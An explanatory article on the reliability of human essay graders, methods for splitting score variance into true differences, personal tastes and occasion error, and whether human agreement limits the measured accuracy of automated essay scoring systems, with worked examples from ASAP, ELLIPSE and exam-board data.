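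Cohen says the method underestimates some graders' reliability when graders hold different standards. In a longer report from 2016, Cohen simulated two groups of 15 graders, with a different standard in each group. Their actual reliabilities averaged 0.76. The estimates averaged 0.71 when the two standards correlated at 0.9, and 0.67 when they correlated at 0.8. Estimating reliability separately within each group brought the averages to within about 0.01 of the actual value.

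That remedy works only for tastes that several graders share. In the 60/15/25 example, each grader's tastes are unique, so there are no groups to separate. The data would still pass the check, because a single pattern explains correlations that are all 0.60. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that the estimates measure self-consistency.

Cohen's other evidence has the same limitation. He correlated each grader's scores with the average of the other 12 graders' scores, then corrected for the small error left in that average. The results were within about 0.01 of his original estimates, which he considers strong support for them. But averaging 12 graders' scores cancels out most of their personal tastes, so this calculation also treats a grader's own tastes as error. In the 60/15/25 example, it would also give 0.60.

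### Dividing the variance by source

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues presented in a 1972 book, takes a broader approach. It divides the variance in scores between several sources, such as candidates, questions and graders. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, sets out a simple version for people answering test questions. For graders marking essays, the same model is:

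score = overall average + essay's quality + grader's severity + grader's reaction to this essay + occasion error

The stable personal difference is the grader's reaction to a particular essay. Statisticians call it an interaction because it is specific to that combination of grader and essay.

When every grader marks every essay once, researchers can estimate the variance due to essay quality and the variance due to severity. They can't separate the last two parts, because each grader gives each essay only one score. Suppose an essay's average mark is 58, and a grader of average severity gives it 50. The grader may dislike the essay's style or may have missed a paragraph. More graders or essays would improve the estimate of the two variances combined, called the residual, but wouldn't help to divide it. In the 60/15/25 example, the residual is 40.

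If the same grader marks the essay again and gives it 51, dislike is the more likely explanation, whereas a 58 would suggest a lapse. Across many essays, half the variance of the changes between markings is occasion error. In the example, the changes have a variance of 50, so occasion error is 25 and the remaining 15 units of the residual are personal differences.

Using several questions separates the sources of variance a little further. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025) divides the variance in essay scores into seven components: candidates, essay prompts, graders, the three pairings of these, and all three together. The pairing of candidates and graders shows whether a grader favours a particular candidate across all of that candidate's answers. But a grader's reaction to one answer still can't be separated from occasion error, which is the variation in how the same grader marks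 the same answer at different times.

*Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) describes an analysis of this kind, in which 40 graders marked three history essays by each of 30 candidates. Graders' favouring of particular candidates accounted for about 2 per cent of the variance. The residual was at most 13 per cent, and there was no way to tell how much of it came from graders' inconsistency with themselves.

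The terms researchers use can suggest that they have separated a grader's inconsistency from the grader's steady tastes when they haven't. Longford (1993), in *Reliability of Essay Rating and Score Adjustment*, divides differences between graders' scores into severity and "rater inconsistency". If each grader reads an essay only once, that inconsistency includes steady tastes. Baird and colleagues use "intra-rater effects" for interactions, such as a grader being unusually harsh on one candidate or question, which may recur every time the grader marks the same answer.

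The standard calculations also need data that examination boards rarely have, because most graders never see most scripts in live marking. Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Human Scoring Using Generalizability Theory*, adapt the method to ordinary double marking, where many combinations of grader and response are missing. This makes the residual easier to estimate, but a board would still need repeated markings by the same grader to separate that grader's inconsistency from the rest of the residual.

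### An example from psychology exams

Baird and colleagues analysed marking data from AS-level exams, which students in England usually take a year before their final A-levels. In live marking, only one grader marked each answer, so the researchers couldn't separate differences between candidates from graders' errors, even with more than 60,000 psychology marks a year.

They learned more from the much smaller set of answers that the principal examiner had already marked for routine checks on graders. In 2011 this set had 17 to 20 answers to each psychology question, and up to 17 graders marked each answer independently. The table breaks down the variance in their marks for each question.

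| Question | Maximum mark | Differences between answers | Severity | Residual | Reliability of a single mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | 94% | 1% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 12b | 5 | 74% | 3% | 23% | 0.77 |
| 15a | 4 | 70% | 5% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 77% | 3% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 17 | 4 | 46% | 4% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 18 | 5 | 29% | 9% | 63% | 0.32 |
| 19b | 5 | 74% | 4% | 22% | 0.77 |
| 19c | 12 | 73% | 7% | 20% | 0.80 |

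The reliability in the last column leaves out severity, so it is the variance due to differences between answers divided by that variance plus the residual. It is also a lower limit on a typical grader's self-consistency. Self-consistency equals this reliability if the whole residual is occasion error, and is 1.00 if the whole residual is personal differences.

For question 11, self-consistency must therefore be between 0.95 and 1.00, so re-marking could add very little information. For question 18, it could be anywhere from 0.32 to 1.00, because the graders may have had firm but conflicting opinions or been close to guessing.

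Part of the contrast arises because the answers to question 18 were much closer in quality than those to question 11. If their quality had varied as much, the reliability for question 18 would have been 0.76, with no change in the marking. But the residual was also more than five times as large for question 18, so graders did disagree more about it.

These figures may not apply to ordinary answers. The senior examiner selected the answers for particular qualities, perhaps because they were hard to mark, and fewer than 20 answers per question is too few for precise estimates. Baird and colleagues recommend larger, random samples.

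### How much re-marking is needed?

A programme that already has good estimates of the residual variance needs only a modest amount of re-marking to split it into occasion error and personal differences. For question 18, the residual variance was 0.88 and the variance between answers was 0.41. Suppose the graders had marked the same answers again and the changes in their marks had a variance of 0.80. Occasion error would be half of that, 0.40, leaving 0.48 for personal differences. Self-consistency would then be (0.41 + 0.48)/(0.41 + 0.88), or about 0.69, more than twice the reliability in the table.

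In the 60/15/25 example, if ten graders each re-marked 40 essays, the programme could estimate the group's 25 units of occasion error to within about 3.5 units. Forty essays each would be too few to compare individual graders closely. Memory of the first marking would also still make occasion error look smaller than it is.

The programme could save money by choosing questions with a large residual for re-marking. Re-marking answers to question 11 could change the estimate of self-consistency by at most 0.05, so questions 17 and 18 would be a better place to start. Baird and colleagues suggest having two graders mark these questions independently, but a second reading by the same grader would help almost as much if most of the residual is occasion error.

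## Does human inconsistency set a ceiling on machine scoring?

Researchers often claim that a machine can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) found six explicit statements of it in research on language software, some by leading figures. (This is Kevin Bretonnel Cohen, not the Cohen who estimated graders' reliability from trios.) Resnik and Lin, for example, wrote that agreement between human labellers "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". None of the six papers gave a source for the claim, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one.

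A machine can match a grader's scores more closely than a second grader does, or than the same grader does on re-marking. This is possible because two human scores both contain error, while a perfect machine's score adds none to the error already in the human score it is compared with.

In the 60/15/25 example, the difference between two graders' marks for the same essay has a standard deviation of 8.9 marks. If a machine gave every essay its true score, the difference between its mark and a grader's would have a standard deviation of only 6.3 marks.

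### The square-root limit

Suppose a machine gives every essay its true score T, and we compare these scores with one grader's scores X, where X = T + E. Because the errors are uncorrelated with the true scores, the covariance of T and X is simply the variance of T. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

correlation = variance of T / (standard deviation of T × standard deviation of X)

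This simplifies to the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of X. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, so:

highest correlation = √reliability

Reliability ranges from 0 to 1, so its square root is larger than reliability itself except at those two endpoints. The two graders in the example correlate at 0.60, but a model that predicted their shared true score perfectly would correlate with either grader at √0.60, or about 0.77.

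A model of one particular grader can predict that grader's marks even better, because it can also learn the grader's stable personal differences. These and the true differences make up 75 of the 100 units of variance, so a perfect model's scores would correlate with the grader's marks at √0.75, or about 0.87. When the grader re-marks the same work, the two sets of marks correlate at only 0.75.

The table compares both models with a second marking by the named grader.

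| | Correlation with the named grader's first marks | With another grader's marks | With the mean of two other graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second marking by the named grader | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Perfect model of the named grader | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Perfect model of the shared true score | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The figure 0.87 appears twice by coincidence, because two different shares both equal three quarters. The named grader's settled opinions account for 75 of the 100 units in that grader's marks, and true differences account for 60 of the 80 units in the mean of two graders' marks.

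Both models beat the human in every column. The model of the named grader agrees best with that grader but less well with everyone else, so the limit depends on whose scores developers use for the test.

Real models also make errors. If we test a model against one grader's marks, it exceeds the graders' correlation of 0.60 with each other only when its error variance is below 40, which makes it more accurate than a single grader. The threshold rises to 65 if we test the model against the mean of two graders' marks. A model can therefore "exceed human agreement" while being much less accurate than one grader, because the mean contains less random error than the single grader's marks we used to measure human agreement.

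These limits also assume that the model's only inputs are the essay and perhaps the grader's identity. If 5 of the 25 units of occasion error came from the influence of the previous script, a model that also had the marking order could reproduce that error and reach a correlation of √0.80, or 0.89, with the named grader's marks.

### Do real systems beat human agreement?

Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems in six papers that scored higher than the level of agreement between humans. Their tasks included picking out medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in recordings of trials. The systems' median performance was 0.84, while median human agreement was 0.75. Most of the papers measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a system's positive labels that are right with the share of real positives it finds.

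The 20 systems show that beating human agreement is possible, but not that it is common, because the researchers searched for papers in which it had happened. Other systems they examined fell well short, with a median of 0.59 against human agreement of 0.76. Comparing F1 with kappa, the usual measure of human agreement, is also a problem because the two are equivalent only when labellers almost never agree by chance. In some tasks, part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of measure.

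*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoided this problem by using the same measure for people and machines in a simulation. Two simulated labellers marked items yes or no, and were more likely to say yes the higher an item's value on a single scale. Each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to the training labels.

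Over 100 repetitions of the simulation, the labellers agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16 and with the model at about 0.35. For any given item, every labeller had the same probability of saying yes, so the simulation also describes one person labelling the test items twice. Richie and colleagues point out that their conclusion therefore applies to self-consistency too.

They then made the task harder for the model by giving the labellers different thresholds for saying yes, varying how random the labellers' answers were, and withholding some of the labellers' information from the model. In some runs they also made the model's answers partly random. The model still beat human agreement in more than four-fifths of the 54 combinations. In every combination where it lost, it lacked information that the labellers had, and in all but one of these its answers were also partly random.

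The model's advantage grew when the two labellers used different thresholds, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

The claim may have seemed right for so long because older systems missed much of what people notice in a text, so they usually fell short of human agreement. They also tended to do better on tasks where people agreed more. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compares classifiers with human labellers in 13 languages and proposes that agreement between labellers is roughly an upper bound on classifier performance. Both the classifiers and the labellers did barely better than chance for Albanian and Spanish. Richie and colleagues cite this paper as a possible example of mistaking a correlation for a limit.

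Roberts and colleagues, whose system for clinical notes was among the 20, offer a more defensible reading. *SemClinBr*, an article about a collection of Portuguese clinical notes, quotes their view that human agreement shows how hard a task is and is not an upper bound on machine performance.

The mistake has had practical consequences. Richie and colleagues describe how Hill and colleagues collected new human judgements of word similarity in 2015, partly because software had already reached the level of human agreement on the older sets. Researchers could probably still have used those sets to tell which programs were better. Richie and colleagues also found the claim in a 2020 paper on essay scoring by Mayfield and Black.

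### What does re-marking add?

Agreement between graders shows how much of their score variance reflects true differences, but not how much of the rest a model could learn. Although the three patterns of variance from the opening section all give an interrater correlation of 0.60, a model of one grader could learn much more of the remaining variance in some than in others.

| True differences / personal differences / occasion error | Highest correlation for a model of the shared true score | Highest correlation for a model of the named grader |
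|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 / 0 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 60 / 15 / 25 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 60 / 0 / 40 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Suppose a developer's model correlates at 0.77 with one grader's marks. If graders always give the same work the same mark, the remaining disagreement comes from this grader's stable opinions, and the model could in principle learn to predict the marks perfectly. If graders differ only because their marks vary randomly from one occasion to the next, the remaining disagreement is unpredictable. The developer can distinguish these cases only by having the same grader mark the same work again.

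Models learn differences between individual labellers. The blog post *Annotators vs. Tasks* (2022) describes experiments in which adding each labeller's identity to the training data improved a model's performance. Models could also identify fairly accurately which of the five busiest labellers had labelled an item.

*Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports a similar result for recordings of brain activity. On recordings labelled by a single team, models agreed with the labels more often than experts usually agree with each other, which the paper attributes to the models having learned that team's judgement. On a second dataset, where the paper expects the usual limit to apply, the models came close to the top of the 82 to 88 per cent range that earlier studies had found for experts.

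The amount of stable disagreement between labellers seems to vary by task. When Abercrombie and colleagues asked labellers whether one sentence followed from another, the labellers agreed with one another 59 per cent of the time and with their own earlier answers 73 per cent of the time. For judging whether a text was positive, negative or neutral, the figures were 64 and 69 per cent. The larger gap on the first task suggests that a model of individual labellers would have more to learn there, although 16 people and 50 texts per task are too few to be sure.

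An examination board wouldn't normally want a machine to copy one grader's tastes. Re-marking data are still useful to it, because they show how far graders with settled views would disagree with even a perfect machine. In the 60/15/25 example, if we could remove all the occasion error from a grader's marks, they would correlate with the true scores at √(60/75), or 0.89, with a real difference of opinion keeping the correlation below 1.

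Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* to judge software that detects abusive comments and misinformation. They estimate each person's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. They use repeated questions to estimate how often people depart from their primary label, or approximate that rate from the pattern of labels if the dataset has no repeats. They then compare the software's answer with each person's primary label instead of a single majority verdict.

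Developers have reported scores of up to 0.95 on the well-known task of detecting toxic comments, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gordon and colleagues found that even a classifier that matched the combined verdict on every comment would score only 0.73 against people's own settled opinions. Many people firmly disagreed with the majority, and combining the labels had hidden this.

A ceiling calculated from re-marking also depends on how well the re-marking was done. If remembering the first marks raises the grader's correlation from 0.75 to 0.85, as in the earlier example, the calculated limit for a model of that grader rises from 0.87 to 0.92. A developer could then spend months trying to get the model above its real limit of 0.87.

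### Uto's two ceilings for essay scoring

Uto applies the square-root limit to public essay datasets in which the machine predicts the mean or sum of two graders' scores. The theoretical ceiling is the QWK a model would reach if it predicted every true score perfectly. The human-like ceiling is the QWK of a model that makes as much error as one human grader, which is a useful target when a machine is meant to replace one of the two graders.

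theoretical ceiling = √(reliability of the mean score)

human-like ceiling = √(reliability of one grader's score × reliability of the mean score)

Researchers can estimate both reliabilities from the two scores each essay already has. Averaging two scores halves the error variance, so if one grader's reliability is r, the mean has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r). In the 60/15/25 example, the mean's reliability is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, which puts the theoretical ceiling at 0.87 and the human-like ceiling at 0.67.

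Strictly, both formulas give correlations. Uto converts them to QWK with an approximation, in which s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the predicted and human scores and d is the difference between their averages:

QWK ≈ correlation × 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

The fraction is 1 when the two sets of scores have the same average and spread, and less than 1 otherwise. The ceilings therefore assume that developers have adjusted the machine's scores to match the human scores in both.

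Uto first tested the formulas on simulated scores. Each simulation had 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10 and two graders whose errors were independent and of equal size. The table shows results averaged over 100 repetitions for four of the five error levels.

| Standard deviation of graders' errors | QWK of a perfect model | Theoretical ceiling | Human-like ceiling | QWK between graders |
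|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.919 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.749 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.563 | 0.482 |

The calculated ceiling is never more than about 0.01 too high. Agreement between graders is close to the ceiling when they make few errors, but it falls much faster than the ceiling as errors grow. With the largest errors, the graders agree at 0.48, while a perfect model reaches 0.80. The simulation tests the formulas well, but it doesn't test the assumption that errors are independent and equal, because Uto built that assumption into the data.

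### How close are scoring models to the ceilings?

Uto then calculated the ceilings for two real datasets. ASAP, from the 2012 Automated Student Assessment Prize competition, has nearly 13,000 school essays on eight prompts. ELLIPSE has about 6,500 essays by learners of English. Two graders from a pool of 26 scored each essay for six traits, such as grammar and cohesion.

We can reproduce the figures for the first ASAP prompt by hand. The QWK between the two graders is 0.721. Uto estimates reliability with an intraclass correlation, but using 0.721 gives the same result to three decimal places:

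- reliability of the mean = 2 × 0.721 / 1.721 = 0.838
- theoretical ceiling = √0.838 = 0.915
- human-like ceiling = √(0.721 × 0.838) = 0.777

Uto trained a standard scoring model based on BERT, a widely used language model, and it reached 0.803 on this prompt. A stronger model called NPCR, which scores an essay by comparing it with reference essays, reached 0.856. Both results are higher than the human-like ceiling and the agreement between graders, but lower than the theoretical ceiling.

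Dividing a model's result by the theoretical ceiling gives a rough estimate of its correlation with the true scores. The estimate is 0.88 for the BERT model and 0.94 for NPCR, compared with √0.721, or 0.85, for a single grader. If Uto's assumptions hold, both models are more accurate than a single grader on this prompt.

The table shows the averages for each dataset. The stronger model is NPCR for ASAP and MTAA, which scores several traits together, for ELLIPSE.

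| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| QWK between graders | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT model | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, machine scoring can exceed the level of agreement between human graders. The BERT model already reaches that level, MTAA scores far higher, and there is still room to improve on MTAA.

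The two stronger models' results come from slightly different set-ups, so the comparison is approximate. NPCR's developers appear to have used ASAP's own combined scores, which for prompts 2 to 6 are the higher or lower of the two graders' scores, not their mean. Prompt 8 has its own rule. MTAA's developers pooled ELLIPSE's official training and test essays and re-split them. The fairest comparisons are for ASAP prompts 1 and 7, where the combined score is the sum of the two graders' scores. NPCR beats the human-like ceiling on these prompts by 0.08 and 0.06 respectively.

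The newest results on ASAP are similar. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write feedback on an essay and then score it, rewarding it for useful feedback and for scores close to the human ones. Its average QWK was 0.803, the best so far for a large language model on this dataset. They note that this is close to Uto's human-like ceiling of 0.805.

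But the average obscures differences between prompts. The model beats the human-like ceiling on prompts 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and falls short on prompts 2, 3 and 4, with the largest gap, 0.12, on prompt 2. NPCR beats and misses the ceiling on the same prompts. Differences in how the target scores were combined can't fully explain this, because they also affect prompts 5 and 6, where both models beat the ceiling. A testing programme should therefore compare a model with the ceiling for its own prompt, since a model that could replace a grader on one prompt may be worse than a grader on another.

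Jin and colleagues also tested two powerful general-purpose models without training them on scored essays. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.430 and Qwen3.7-Max 0.446, far below the agreement between graders. Both graded too harshly. When the researchers made the models explain why an essay didn't deserve the next lower score, the averages rose to 0.471 and 0.506. Some of the original shortfall therefore came from harsh grading, which lowers QWK even when a model ranks the essays correctly.

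In *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an extended version of ASAP that includes scores for separate traits. On overall scores, their model's agreement with graders was 0.781, which is higher than the graders' agreement with each other (0.754) but still well below the theoretical ceiling. They write that the model agrees with graders almost as closely as graders agree with each other, because they compare the human figure, which is for overall scores only, with the model's averages across traits and prompts (0.714 and 0.732).

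*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) shows how low a bar human agreement can be. Its system, which has no special training in essay scoring, beat the human agreement reported for ASAP prompts 7 and 8. On prompt 7, however, its average QWK was 0.638, while a model with such training reached 0.749. (These averages seem to cover separate traits, so they aren't comparable with Uto's figures for the same prompts.)

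### When is the calculated ceiling wrong?

The most serious objection is that graders may make the same mistakes, which Uto's calculation would count as part of the true score. Uto acknowledges that averaging scores doesn't remove a bias the graders share, and that the real ceiling for an ideal model may then be lower than the calculated one.

How much this matters depends on whether a model can detect the cause of the mistake in the essay. Suppose 10 of the 60 units of apparently true variance come from all graders overrating long essays. The calculated ceiling for the mean of two graders is still 0.87. A model that gave every essay the score it deserved would reach only √(50/80), or 0.79, while a model that also overrated long essays could reach the full 0.87. The ceiling on measured agreement is therefore correct, even though the model that reaches it scores essays less accurately.

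Some mistakes that graders share can't be predicted from the essay. If two graders discuss each essay before scoring it, one grader's misreading can affect both scores. Suppose these discussions make 10 of the 25 units of occasion error common to both graders. Their correlation rises to 0.70 and the calculated ceiling to 0.91, but that ceiling is too high, because a perfect model of the true score would reach only √(60/85), or 0.84. The remedy is to have graders work independently on the essays used for testing, since no later calculation can separate a shared misreading from real agreement.

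The assumption that all graders make equally large errors is also unrealistic, but dropping it has little effect on the theoretical ceiling. If one grader has an error variance of 10 and the other 70, the mean of their scores has the same error variance as the mean from two graders with 40 each, so the ceiling stays at 0.87.

The human-like ceiling is harder to interpret when graders differ in reliability. In this example it is still 0.67, but a machine as accurate as the steadier grader would reach 0.80, and one as accurate as the more erratic grader only 0.59. A model that scores 0.70 could improve the marking if it replaced the erratic grader but make it worse if it replaced the steadier one. A programme needs reliability figures for individual graders before replacing any of them, but most public datasets don't identify who gave which score.

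Grading errors may also be larger for some essays than for others. A ceiling for a whole dataset averages over easy and difficult cases, so it is a poor guide to the ceiling for a particular group of essays. The ceiling also falls when essays are closer in quality. For the selective class in the opening section, whose true scores had a variance of only 20, a perfect model's scores would correlate with one grader's at √(20/60), or 0.58.

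Coarse scales cause a different problem, because a machine that must give whole scores can't place an essay between two of them. Richie and colleagues' simulation is an extreme case, with only two possible answers. The labellers' agreement of 0.16 implies a limit of √0.16, or 0.40, but the model reached 0.35. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from having to answer yes or no, since the model had all the relevant information and plenty of training data.

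Rounding made little difference on Uto's simulated 11-point scale. But ASAP prompts 3 and 4 have only four possible scores, and Uto leaves very coarse scales and very uneven distributions of scores for future work. In both simulations rounding made the calculated ceiling too high, so on a coarse scale a model may have less room for improvement than it appears to. A researcher can check this by simulating graders on the actual scale.

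Uto doesn't give confidence intervals for the ceilings either, but sampling uncertainty is small for ASAP. The theoretical ceiling is between roughly 0.91 and 0.92 for the first prompt, which has about 1,800 essays, and between about 0.86 and 0.90 for the eighth, which has 723. Neither range is close to the models' results in the table.

### A limit on measurement

The ceiling limits a model's measured agreement with a particular set of human scores, not how well the model can score essays. The next table shows how that agreement changes for a perfect model of the true score in the 60/15/25 example as we add more human markings to the test.

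| Markings averaged for each essay | Each by a different grader | All by the same grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The model's scores are perfect and stay the same throughout, so their correlation with the human scores rises only because the human scores improve. Having one grader re-mark the work helps less, and could never raise the correlation above 0.89, because that grader's personal differences remain.

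A model can also score more accurately than the graders who marked its training essays, as in Richie and colleagues' simulation, but it will probably learn any biases those graders share.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that, for software that sorts items into categories, accuracy measured against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. No such guarantee can cover a bias the software has learned from the labellers, because copying their mistakes raises measured accuracy while lowering true accuracy.

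Measured agreement can rise while scoring gets worse. Error makes human scores more spread out than true scores. In the 60/15/25 example, a model that predicts every true score exactly has a QWK of 0.857 with the mean of two graders. If its developer stretches the predictions to match the spread of the human scores, QWK rises to 0.866, but the predictions then have errors with a standard deviation of 1.2 marks.

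Choi and colleagues use a similar adjustment called Score Alignment, which shifts and stretches a model's predictions after training. It raised the average QWK across traits from 0.701 to 0.712. It may well have corrected a fault, since scoring models often avoid the ends of the scale. But apart from the effects of rounding, the adjustment leaves the essays in the same order, so the model became no better at telling a stronger essay from a weaker one.

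A model with very high agreement may have learned noise in the data. For this reason, *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) argues that we can't conclude a classifier is better just because it outperforms a reasonable model of a human. A fresh test set guards against this problem, because a model can't learn the random errors in new essays' scores in advance. But researchers have used the ASAP essays for more than a decade, and if they try hundreds of models on the same essays and publish the best, some of the winning margin will be luck.

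The same paper examines a popular dataset for detecting controversial topics and concludes that it can no longer show which of the best methods is better. More data with the same level of human agreement would help, because small differences between methods would be easier to distinguish from chance. For essays, a developer could also pay more graders to mark the existing test set. With four graders per essay instead of two, the limit in the 60/15/25 example rises from 0.87 to 0.93, and a model that had seemed close to perfect might still have plenty of room to improve.

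## How do testing programmes judge machines against human graders?

To evaluate an automated scoring system, a testing programme usually has two people independently score a sample of responses. It then runs the system on the same responses and checks whether the machine agrees with a person about as closely as the two people agree with each other. Foltz (2012), in *Improving Reliability*, describes this comparison as the most common benchmark.

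ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE, reports that its e-rater software agreed with a human grader more closely than two human graders agreed with each other. The finding comes from a 2010 study by Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, which used essay tasks from the GRE and from TOEFL, a test of English.

### The usual thresholds

The best-known rules for accepting machine scoring come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), by Williamson, Xi and Breyer of ETS. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) lists the thresholds that testing programmes have taken from the 2012 framework.

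| Measure | How to calculate it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | QWK or correlation between machine and human scores | 0.70 or higher |
| Degradation | QWK between two graders, minus QWK between machine and grader | Less than 0.10 |
| Standardised mean difference | Machine's average minus human average, divided by the standard deviation of scores | Less than 0.15 |

The 0.70 threshold was chosen because its square is 0.49, which means the machine accounts for roughly half the variance in the human scores. But part of the rest is the graders' own error, which no machine could predict. If two graders' scores correlate at less than 0.49, even a machine that gave every response its true score would fall short of 0.70.

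Williamson and colleagues wrote guidelines for machines that complement human graders in high-stakes tests. Agreement with human graders is only one of the five kinds of evidence they ask for. The others are whether the machine suits the test's purpose, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether the scores are consistent across tasks and test forms, and how they affect different groups of candidates.

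The thresholds remain in use. Casabianca and colleagues wrote in 2023 that large-scale programmes still relied heavily on the 2012 framework. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's school tests, includes exact agreement and QWK among its measures. In *Optimizing Reliability Scoring for ILSAs*, Jung, Bezirhan and von Davier (2025) call scoring by two or more independent graders a foundational practice, although programmes often save money by double-scoring only a random subset of responses.

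### The same machine can pass or fail

Suppose a machine's scores correlate at 0.80 with the true scores and have the same average and spread as the graders' scores, so that QWK equals the correlation. The machine's agreement with one grader is then 0.80 times the square root of that grader's reliability. The table shows this agreement for the same machine with five groups of graders.

| Agreement between graders | Machine's agreement with one grader | Degradation | Reaches 0.70? | Degradation below 0.10? |
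|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | Yes | No |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 | No | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.51 | −0.11 | No | Yes |

Worse graders make the degradation threshold easier to meet and the 0.70 threshold harder. A programme that used only the degradation threshold would reject this machine if the programme's graders were excellent and rate it better than human if they were poor.

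Much weaker machines can pass the same way. If graders agree with each other at only 0.40, a machine whose scores correlate at 0.65 with the true scores would agree with a grader at 0.41. That is higher than the agreement between graders, even though the machine would account for only 42 per cent of the variation in true scores.

That machine would fail the 0.70 threshold, but a programme can make this threshold easier to meet too, by comparing a machine's scores with the mean of two graders' scores. For the graders who agree at 0.70, this raises the first machine's agreement from 0.67 to 0.73. The first machine then passes both tests and appears to beat the graders, although its scores correlate with the true scores at only 0.80, and each grader's at 0.84.

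### What is missing without re-marking

The human agreement reported in these tests is nearly always between different people. A guest editorial on *Rater effects* notes that the standard approach to research on graders in general also relies heavily on interrater indices.

The opening section described three groups of graders with different kinds of error. Within each group, graders agreed with each other at 0.60, so a machine that agrees with individual graders at 0.62 would beat human agreement in all three. But if graders have no occasion error, they would repeat every mark exactly, and replacing a grader with the machine would change a candidate's mark far more than asking the same grader to mark again. If all the error is occasion error, a grader's second marking would match the first at only 0.60, and the machine would match the first slightly better.

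The right comparison depends on who would otherwise do the marking. An examination board that sends each script to whichever grader is free should compare the machine with a different grader, as programmes already do. A teacher considering handing over their marking has more reason to compare the machine with their own second marking of the same scripts. In the 60/15/25 example, the teacher's agreement with themselves is 0.75, and a machine at 0.62 falls well short.

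### The 2012 contest between software companies

The most widely publicised comparison of machines and human graders was part of the ASAP competition. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner tested scoring engines from nine vendors, including ETS and Pearson, on eight sets of school essays from six American states. They concluded that the engines' scores were similar to human scores.

The following year, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that the study measured human and machine reliability differently (Perelman 2024, *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, a reprint). The study compared the two human graders with each other, but compared each machine with the "resolved score", the official score that a state had worked out from its graders' scores.

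States had different rules for setting the resolved score. In four sets, it was the higher of the two graders' scores. Perelman compares this to two people applying for a grading job, only one of whom knows that they will be tested on how well they match the higher of two earlier scores. That applicant can do better by rounding up when unsure.

The table gives the QWK figures from Perelman's critique. The last column estimates the QWK of a machine as accurate as one grader, assuming that graders' errors are independent, equally large and normally distributed. For sums of two scores, this estimate is Uto's human-like ceiling. For the higher of two scores, the error variance is about 68 per cent of a single grader's.

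| Essay set | Resolved score | Two graders | Median of nine engines | Machine as accurate as one grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of both scores | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2, ideas and style | First grader's score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First grader's score | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 3 | Higher score | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Higher score | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 5 | Higher score | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
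| 6 | Higher score | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 7 | Sum of both scores | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8 | Both scores combined, sometimes with a third | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Perelman is right that the comparison favoured the machines. On sets 1, 7 and 8, the typical engine appears to beat the graders by 0.05 to 0.07, but a machine only as accurate as one grader would have done about as well. On set 2, where the machines and the second grader were compared with the same person's scores, the typical engine did clearly worse than the second grader.

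He is less convincing about which sets are unfair. He writes that adding the two scores doesn't bias the results against human graders. This is true of average scores, but adding the scores raises a machine's QWK more than taking the higher score does, because it cancels more of the graders' random error.

Perelman also points out that two graders gave exactly the same score more often than machines exactly matched the resolved score. On set 1, the graders matched 64 per cent of the time and the typical engine 44 per cent. But the method favoured the graders, because they had to match on a scale of six scores, while the machines had to match a total with eleven possible values.

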